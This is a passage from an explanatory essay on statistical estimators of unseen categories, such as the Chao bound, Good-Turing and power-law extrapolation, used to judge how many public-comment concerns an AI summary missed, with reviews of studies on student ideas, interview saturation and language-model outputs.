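| 0.6 | 60% | 12% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 8% | 5 | 13 |

The Chao bound is still a valid minimum in every row, but it is misleading if an auditor treats it as an estimate of the total or as evidence that the list is nearly complete.

Corbet had noticed part of this pattern in his butterflies. According to Eriksson, Corbet wrote that the share of species caught exactly once seemed to stay constant over time.

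### From 88 concerns to 225

In the invented audit, 25 of the 62 concerns are singletons, so $b$ is about 0.4. If the power law holds, the number of concerns in the whole corpus is

$$62\times 25^{0.4}\approx 225$$

The summary lists 25 concerns, so it would have missed about 200, three times the floor of 67. Applying the formula to the missed concerns alone, where 21 of 40 are singletons, gives a similar figure of about 217.

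This estimate depends on the coding too. If the coders wrongly split five doubletons, the sample would have 35 singletons among 67 concerns. That would raise $b$ from 0.40 to 0.52 and the estimated total from about 225 to 360. The estimate also depends on how an agency words its list. The Point Reyes list described earlier would make $b$ about 0.73, though its share of singletons is probably higher than usual.

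The total can be equally large without a power law if many concerns have only one supporter. Suppose 10 of the 21 missed singletons are points that nobody else in the corpus makes. A 4% sample contains one in 25 such concerns on average, so the corpus would have about 250 of them, with a 95% interval from roughly 120 to 460.

The auditor can't tell from the sample which singletons are like this, but can search the other 9,600 comments for each of the 21 points. The search has to be thorough, because overlooking a second supporter who used different words would almost double that concern's contribution to the total. A concern with two supporters has nearly an 8% chance of being in the sample, so each one found stands for about 13 in the corpus, compared with 25 for a concern with one supporter.

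If the auditor could count the supporters of all 40 missed concerns exactly, the sum of these weights would be an unbiased estimate of the number missed, without any assumption about the tail. A language model could do most of the counting, but any mentions it overlooked would raise the estimate.

### What still works

An auditor can still estimate the missing mass well, and heavy tails are where Turing and Good's method is most useful. Ohannessian and Dahleh compared it with guesses that depend only on the sample size $n$. When frequencies fall off quickly, the missing mass shrinks so fast that guessing $1/n$ does about as well. With a heavy tail, no such guess can match the Good-Turing estimate for every distribution. They suggest that this difference explains why the method has succeeded with language but has not caught on in many other fields.

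Their results also imply that under a power law the missing mass shrinks roughly like $n^{-(1-b)}$. With $b$ at 0.5, quadrupling the sample halves the missing mass, so sample coverage keeps improving as the auditor reads, even though the Chao estimate of the list's completeness stays at half.

Ohannessian later proved that under a power law the ratio of the Good-Turing estimate to the true missing mass approaches 1 as the sample grows. This is a stricter test than a small error in percentage points, because the missing mass is shrinking towards zero. The method can fail this test when frequencies fall off very steeply. The chance of a sample having no singletons then persists as the sample grows, and such a sample gives an estimate of zero even though some species are still missing. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) also attributes the failures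 mainly to very light tails.

The relative error can shrink slowly, though. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) gives a rate of about $n^{-b/2}$, so when $b$ is 0.5, halving the relative error takes 16 times as many comments.

The ceiling on how common an undiscovered concern can be also holds, because adding thousands of very rare concerns barely changes it.

### Predicting what more reading would find

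Instead of estimating the total, an auditor can ask how many new concerns another batch of comments would reveal. Good and Toulmin's alternating sum answers this. For a second sample $t$ times the size of the first, the expected number of new concerns is

$$tQ_1 - t^2Q_2 + t^3Q_3 - t^4Q_4 + \dots$$

Assume again that four missed concerns have three mentions each and seven have four. Another 400 comments should then reveal 21 − 8 + 4 − 7 = 10 new missed concerns. Eriksson recently solved the open problem of how to put a sound interval around such a prediction. If each comment raised only one concern, the 95% interval here would run from zero to about 24.

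The formula breaks down soon after that, predicting minus 8 new missed concerns for another 600 comments and minus 70 for another 800. It is still right on average across many samples, but once $t$ is above 1, the powers of $t$ magnify every chance fluctuation in the counts. Common concerns distort the estimate most. The captured concerns average 37 mentions, and with $t$ at 2, a single concern with exactly 37 mentions would add $2^{37}$, or about 137 billion, to the estimate.

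Stopping the sum after a few terms doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate depends too much on the stopping point. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, average over many stopping points. The errors tend to alternate in sign from one stopping point to the next, so they largely cancel. For another 800 comments, one version of their estimator predicts about 20 new missed concerns, which is at least plausible. The method that Efron and Thisted used on Shakespeare is a special case of their method.

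Orlitsky and colleagues proved that their approach works for values of $t$ up to roughly the logarithm of the sample size, and that no method can do much better for every distribution. The logarithm of 900 mentions is about 7, but predicting the rest of the corpus requires a $t$ of 24. At that value, their formula gives minus 225 new missed concerns.

Reading more comments would help little if the corpus grew in proportion. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) found the fastest rate at which the worst-case error can shrink, apart from logarithmic factors. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as much data when there are as many unread comments as read ones, 16 times as much when there are three times as many, and more than 33 million times as much when there are 24 times as many.

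Eriksson's own estimator does better when the second sample is moderately larger than the first. In one test, it used 1,000 people's surnames, drawn according to US census frequencies, to predict how many new surnames would appear among more people. Its 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time, both when the second sample was twice the size of the first and when it was five times the size. Intervals based on the averaging method contained the true number 48% of the time at twice the size and never at five times. An auditor with 10,000 comments would have to read about 1,700 of them to keep the unread comments to five times the number read.

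Every concern in a finite corpus has at least one mention, but this minimum does little to make the total easier to estimate. Orlitsky and colleagues describe a result for populations in which every species has a frequency of at least $1/k$. A sample of roughly $k/\log k$ is then enough to estimate the number of species to within a chosen fraction of $k$. For a corpus of 22,500 mentions, $k$ is 22,500, so the sample would need about 2,200 mentions, multiplied by a factor that depends on the accuracy required. But an error of 1% of $k$ would be 225 concerns, as many as the power law predicts in total.

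### Assuming a shape for the tail

To go further, the auditor has to assume something about concerns nobody has seen. Ohannessian compares this to engineers estimating the probability of a flood higher than any on record, who have to assume that the pattern among large floods continues among even larger ones.

The figure of 225 depends on an assumption of this kind. Eriksson's uncertainty formula gives a 95% interval of about 130 to 320 concerns. This range is much more useful than 51 to 780 missed concerns, but it is valid only if the power law holds. The formula also assumes that each comment raises one concern, whereas comments in the audit raise 2.25 on average, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

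Favaro and Naulet (2021), in *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations*, tested a similar estimator on books, Wikipedia pages, emails and Twitter posts. It was far more accurate than the smoothed alternating sum, but they point out that all these data were already known to follow power laws. They also warn that data can never fully confirm a power law, although they can rule one out. The auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the sample to expect a power law, and so far there is little such evidence for public comments.

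The Pitman-Yor process is a popular Bayesian version of the same idea. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*, describe how it works. After $n$ mentions of $K$ different concerns, the chance that the next mention raises a new one is

$$\frac{\theta+bK}{\theta+n}$$

As before, $b$ controls the tail. The second parameter, $\theta$, mostly affects how the model spreads mentions among the more common concerns. When $b$ is above zero, each new concern raises the chance of finding another, which produces the heavy tail. When $b$ is zero, the number of concerns grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

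Extending the process to a corpus with $N$ mentions gives an expected total of

$$\left(K+\frac{\theta}{b}\right)\left(\frac{\theta+N}{\theta+n}\right)^b-\frac{\theta}{b}$$

The auditor can choose $\theta$ so that the chance of a new concern matches the Good-Turing estimate of 2.8%. The expected total is then about 226 concerns if $b$ is 0.4, 176 if it is 0.2 and 144 if it is zero (using the logarithmic form of the formula). All three versions give the same missing mass, but the highest total is more than 50% higher than the lowest.

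Balocchi and colleagues prove that if the model is correct, a large enough sample will determine $b$, but $\theta$ stays uncertain however large the sample is. The estimate of $\theta$ always depends partly on what the analyst assumed beforehand, so they advise caution.

The Pitman-Yor model is safer for estimating entropy, a measure of diversity, than for counting concerns. Hashino and Tsukuda (2026), in *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman-Yor Process*, use it for entropy and explain that they want to correct a bias rather than identify the process that produced the data. An auditor's count depends much more on whether the assumed tail is right, because it gives every concern the same weight, while entropy gives little weight to any single rare species.

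### Testing the power law on part of the sample

Eriksson suggests testing the model by treating the first part of the data as the whole sample and seeing how well the model predicts the rest. An auditor can do this with many random subsets of the 400 comments and average the results.

With the same assumed counts, and if the other captured concerns are all common, a random 100 of the 400 comments would contain about 33 concerns, 15 of them singletons. That makes $b$ about 0.47. The predicted total for all 400 comments is then $33 \times 4^{0.47}$, or about 63 concerns, and the actual number is 62.

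The power law passes this test, but the test covers only a fourfold increase, and the auditor wants to predict a 25-fold one. The tail could still flatten out beyond the tested range.

The doubletons give some reason to suspect that a power law doesn't fit. With 25 singletons and $b$ at 0.4, a power law predicts seven or eight doubletons, but the sample has 12. If the power law held, chance would produce at least that many about 8% of the time. Calculating $b$ from the ratio of doubletons to singletons gives only 0.04, compared with 0.40 from the share of singletons. Under a power law, the two estimates would roughly agree in a large sample, but with so few rare concerns, the auditor can't tell whether the model is wrong or the counts are noisy.

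Results on real data are also mixed. Eriksson compared several estimators on the words in *Hamlet*, butterfly records, DNA fragments, packs of trading cards and messages on a social network. Neither the power-law estimators nor the alternatives were consistently better. The power-law estimators weren't consistently better even when extrapolating far beyond the sample, where their theoretical advantage is strongest.

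The results for the social network messages looked completely different in the original order than after shuffling. A random audit sample avoids this problem for the corpus it came from. But if the consultation is still open, a test on random subsets can't show how well the model would predict comments that arrive later, when a news story or a campaign may have changed what people write about.

An auditor who reports a power-law total should therefore state the value of $b$ and show how the total would change if that value is wrong. In the invented audit, the total would be about 163 concerns with $b$ at 0.3 and 310 with $b$ at 0.5.

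## How the estimators have done with ideas, interview themes and model answers

None of the evaluations of AI summaries described so far used an unseen-species estimator. The nearest evidence comes from studies that applied these estimators or similar methods to product ideas, interview themes and language models' answers. In most of these studies, nobody knew the true total.

### Student ideas for new products

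Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, studied five sets of 232 to 311 proposals, 1,368 in total, from students taking courses in product development and innovation. One set was about classroom technology, and the others had broader topics, such as new ventures or products for college students. Most students contributed five ideas, without seeing anyone else's.

To find duplicates, 230 raters each read a list of about 75 ideas and grouped any that seemed essentially identical. Kornish and Ulrich counted two ideas as the same if at least 70% of the raters who saw both grouped them together. By this rule, the 311 classroom proposals contained 271 distinct ideas, and the other sets had even fewer repeats.

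They then assumed that every idea was equally likely to occur to someone. If there are $D$ possible ideas, the expected number of distinct ones among $n$ proposals is

$$D\left(1-e^{-n/D}\right)$$

The estimated total for the classroom set is about 1,100 ideas, with a 95% interval from 806 to 1,493. The estimates for the broader sets range from 2,056 to 2,735.

Some ideas are more likely than others, so Kornish and Ulrich also tried a version in which frequencies varied as much as they did in the sample. This raised the estimates by only 4% to 10%, but it is a weak test of how much unequal frequencies matter. In the new-ventures set, 208 of the 220 distinct ideas appeared once and 12 appeared twice, so the revised version assumes that no idea is more than twice as common as any other. That rules out a long tail of ideas that almost nobody would think of. The Chao bound, which doesn't depend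 on the shape of the tail, gives a minimum of about 2,015 ideas for this set. The equal-likelihood estimate is only slightly higher, at 2,165, so it is safer to treat it as roughly a minimum too.

The totals also depend heavily on what counts as the same idea. If two ideas count as the same when half the raters agree, instead of 70%, the classroom set has 216 distinct ideas and the formula gives a total of about 400 instead of 1,100. When Kornish and Ulrich grouped ideas that met a similar need, the estimate fell to 116. With broad categories it fell to 69, of which the students had already found 62. Spangher and colleagues saw the same effect when they matched prompt instructions more coarsely.

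Two of the sets came from the same course in successive years, with the same instructions but different students. The estimated totals were 2,115 and 2,056, so the method gives stable results, though not necessarily accurate ones. Each class had also found at least 85% of the broad categories, according to the formula. Yet the first class had many ideas about cycling and the second had almost none. Such an estimate describes what similar contributors would produce, and even a similar class can have different interests.

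Kornish and Ulrich also checked whether unusual ideas were better. Ideas that resembled many others got slightly higher ratings from fellow students in half of the ten tests, and unusual ideas did not do significantly better in any of them. This is weak evidence about rare concerns in a consultation, where one specialist may know something that nobody else does.

Language models may repeat themselves much more than students do. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* that 4,000 research ideas written by a model contained only about 200 distinct ones. Kornish and Ulrich's formula predicts that 4,000 student proposals would contain about 1,070 to 2,100 distinct ideas, depending on the topic. The comparison is rough because software judged which of the model's ideas were distinct, while people judged the students' ideas. Still, if an auditor asks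 a model to brainstorm possible concerns and it starts repeating itself, the corpus may contain concerns the model hasn't listed.

### When interviewers stop hearing new themes

Researchers who interview people also have to decide when to stop, and many aim for saturation, the point at which new interviews add few or no new themes. Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the concept in 1967 for building theories from interviews, and other researchers later applied it more widely, according to *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*.

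Some researchers have turned saturation into a stopping rule. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes one rule in which researchers analyse an initial set of, say, ten interviews and stop when three more add nothing new. In another rule, by Guest, Namey and Chen, the researcher counts the codes in the first few interviews, divides the number of new codes in each later run of interviews by that count, and stops when the result is 5% or less.

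*Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of Australian aged care homes, used the 5% rule. The number of new codes fell from 22 with the first family carer to none by the fifth. But a random sample of five carers would have about a 5% chance of missing a theme that 45% of carers would raise, and a higher chance of missing a rarer one.

The 5% rule would stop the invented audit far too early. A random 100 of the 400 comments would contain about 33 concerns, and the next three comments would add fewer than one on average. Even one new concern would be 3% of 33, so an auditor following the rule would probably stop there, having found little more than half of the eventual 62 concerns.

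Estimates of how many interviews are enough vary widely. One well-known analysis of 60 interviews found saturation by the twelfth, although its participants were fairly similar and its questions focused. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, found that it took a median of 75 people before the next person would add less than one new item. They used 1,147 interviews from 28 sets, in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits or the characteristics of a good team leader.

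They estimated the total number of items in two ways. First, they fitted a curve to the number of new items each person added and extended it to an unlimited number of people. Second, they used capture-recapture, treating each person's answers as a separate list and allowing for some items being better known than others. The table shows some of their results.

| Topic | People | Items found | Total from the curve | Total from capture-recapture |
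|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits | 33 | 62 | 53 | 73 |
| Holidays, group A | 24 | 62 | 57 | 100 |
| Holidays, group B | 23 | 90 | 263 | 200 |
| Good team leader, group A | 36 | 151 | 261 | 1,165 |
| Good team leader, group B | 31 | 141 | 336 | 619 |
| Cultural industries | 29 | 203 | 256 | 2,478 |

For fruits and one of the holiday groups, the curve gives a total lower than the number of items people listed. Capture-recapture avoids that error, but its estimate for one holiday group is double its estimate for the other, even though both groups answered the same question and holidays have well-known names.

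The lists about leaders and teams are the most like public comments, because people were giving opinions in their own words. Almost everyone who listed fruits included apples, but only a third of group A gave the most common quality of a good leader, being a good listener. For all five of these lists, capture-recapture estimated totals four to twelve times the number of items found. The best-fitting model for these lists assumed a gamma distribution, and its estimates had very large standard errors. For most of the other topics, the capture-recapture figure was a Chao lower bound.

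Weller and colleagues suggest aiming for the most widely shared items instead of all of them. In 26 of the 28 sets, the first ten people named at least 95% of the items that at least four of 20 people mentioned. The ten people appear to be among the 20, which makes this result less impressive. If so, even an item that only four of the 20 mentioned would have a 96% chance of coming up in the first ten interviews.

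Short answers make a list look complete too soon. When Weller and colleagues kept only the first three items from each person, the median number of people needed for saturation fell from 75 to 16, but the shortened lists also contained far fewer items. For example, ten people named 102 scary things in their full lists and only 18 in the shortened ones. Public comments are often short too. If people write down only their main points, the audit can estimate how many concerns the comments contain, but not how many the commenters have.

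The average prevalence of themes can mislead as well. If every theme has a 20% chance of coming up in each interview, 11 interviews are enough to find 90% of them. Weller and colleagues cite a model by Lowe and colleagues in which some themes are more common than others. With the same average prevalence, finding 90% of them takes 36 interviews under that model.

### How well small samples predicted later themes

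*Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (Squire, Giombi and colleagues, 2024) tracked when each code first appeared in five health studies of 30 to 70 interviews. It took 15 to 23 interviews for 90% of the codes to appear. New codes then kept appearing until the last interview or one of the last few, and about half of these late codes occurred in only one interview. The 90% is a share of the codes that eventually appeared, so it excludes themes that nobody raised.

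These lists grew slowly. If they followed a power law, the tail parameter $b$ would be about 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.4 in the invented audit. But the interviewers had prepared their questions, and researchers had written most of the late codes into their codebooks before the analysis. An open invitation to comment would probably produce a heavier tail.

*Point of data saturation was assessed using resampling methods in a survey* used patients' answers about the burden of their treatment. Random subsets of 150 patients contained 92% of the themes from the full study. After 100 patients, there was still a 12% chance that the next one would raise a new theme. The full list serves as a benchmark, although it contains only the themes that coders found. The subsets show how much a smaller study would have missed. A harder test would be to predict the missing 8% from only 150 answers.

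A later model by Tran and colleagues, adapted from ecology, extrapolates the growth of a list of themes, assuming that themes occur independently. According to Weller and colleagues, it predicted less than one new theme per person once a study had more than 50 participants. That rate is a very low standard of completeness. In the invented audit, the auditor is finding only 0.06 new concerns per comment after 400 comments, yet the summary has missed at least 26 that the auditor still hasn't found.

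Fofana, Bazeley and Regnault (2020), in *Applying a mixed methods design to test saturation for qualitative data*, used how often each theme came up in the first nine of 12 interviews with nurses to predict how often it came up in the last three. The prediction explained 51% of the variation, which they took as evidence of saturation on the main themes. But the analysis covers only the 67 themes that the nurses raised, so it can't show how many others there might be.

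In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Braun and Clarke question whether saturation is a useful concept for thematic analysis and disagree with attempts to say how many interviews are enough. An audit has a similar problem, because coders can make new concerns stop appearing by using broader categories.

### Theorems a model hasn't named

Language models are easier to test than people because researchers can ask them the same question thousands of times. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many mathematical theorems a model could name but had not yet named. They asked nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, for 20 theorems at a time and repeated the request 30,000 times. They checked each name against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, and merged names that led to the same page. They did the same for diseases with a standard medical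 catalogue.

The study estimated the number of unseen theorems with the smoothed alternating sum by Orlitsky and colleagues. The method was tested by hiding between half and three-quarters of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. Averaged over 100 random splits, the predictions were close to the true numbers. This is good evidence that the method works on text when the hidden part is up to three times the size of the sample.

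But Li and colleagues report totals for 100 times as many answers as they collected, far beyond the range of that test. ChatGPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and ChatGPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals put ChatGPT-4o ahead, by 1,189 to 1,064. Li and colleagues point out that ChatGPT-4o had more training data, so this order is plausible. Some of their other totals are impossible. They estimate that Gemini 1.5 Flash can name 515 theorems but only 478 mathematical results of all kinds, including theorems. For DeepSeek-V3, they estimate 241 theorems but only 203 results of all kinds. For Mistral 7B, they estimate 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases altogether.

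Li and colleagues chose a factor of 100 because the estimates level off at about 80. The formula would make them level off whatever the model knew. It uses only the first six, eight or ten frequency counts, and as the extrapolation gets longer, the weights on those counts approach fixed numbers. With six counts, the estimated number of unseen items approaches

$$6Q_1-15Q_2+20Q_3-15Q_4+6Q_5-Q_6$$

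This is a sixth-order version of the jackknife, and its large weights make it unstable when the counts are small. With the frequency counts assumed earlier for the invented audit, the six-count formula predicts about minus 9 new missed concerns in the other 9,600 comments.

Li and colleagues also asked the models open-ended questions, such as what their dream job would be, and used embeddings to group similar answers. These answers resemble public comments more than theorem names do, but the tests with hidden answers covered only theorems and diseases.

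### Counting meanings in ten answers

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) used much smaller samples in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They asked a model the same question ten times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and estimated how many different meanings the model could produce, which they call the semantic alphabet size. A model that gives many different answers to a factual question is often unsure of the right one.

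Counting the distinct meanings in ten answers tends to underestimate the total. Suppose a model's answers have five possible meanings whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. The rarest meaning makes up about 9% of the answers, and a sample of ten will miss one of the five on average.

To correct for this, McCabe and colleagues divide the number of meanings found by the estimated sample coverage. The same formula gave too low a total for the invented audit. They instead use a measure of how similar the answers are if it is higher than the formula's result or if all ten answers have different meanings.

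The researchers could not check the estimated number of meanings because nobody knows the true number. Instead, they used the estimate to calculate entropy, a measure of how varied the answers are, and compared the result with the entropy of 100 answers. Uncorrected estimates from ten answers were too low on average. The correction reduced the error for all five models on all four sets of questions. For Mistral on biomedical questions, for example, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73.

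As with the Pitman-Yor model, a good estimate of entropy doesn't guarantee a good count. The estimated number of meanings was also among the best ways to detect wrong answers, but detection only requires the estimate to be higher when the model is wrong than when it is right. An auditor who reports how many concerns were missed needs the number itself to be correct.

### What carries over to public comments

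The tests on theorems suggest that an auditor who has coded 400 comments could make a reasonable prediction for the next few hundred. The errors would probably be larger than in those tests, because the auditor has only 900 mentions, while the models produced hundreds of thousands of answers. Two coders may also disagree about whether two comments raise the same concern, whereas it is easy to check whether two names refer to the same theorem.

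Repeated answers from a model are independent, while people who comment on a proposal may have read the same news or signed the same letter. But the commenters don't have to be independent of one another, because the auditor draws comments at random from a fixed corpus. The auditor still has to allow for one comment containing several concerns.

The effect of using broad or narrow categories almost certainly applies to comments too, but the recommended numbers of interviews don't. Interviewers can ask people to say more, and they often speak to similar people about a few topics. Twelve interviews may cover the main themes of such a study, but 12 random comments have an 89% chance of missing a concern that 1% of commenters raise.

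The estimated totals are the weakest evidence. Kornish and Ulrich's estimate of about 1,100 classroom ideas is for an unlimited number of similar students, so nobody can check it. A closed consultation has a fixed number of comments, so once the coding rules are set, someone can find the true number of concerns by reading them all. This is much like the tests by Briand and colleagues, which used software documents with known defects.

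Researchers could test the estimators on a consultation in which analysts have already coded every comment without a fixed list of themes. They could draw 400 comments at random, calculate the Chao bound and the power-law total, and compare both with the number of themes in the full list. Repeating this with a thousand random samples would show how often the bound exceeds the true number and how far the power-law total is from it. The test would take very little extra work because the comments are already coded.
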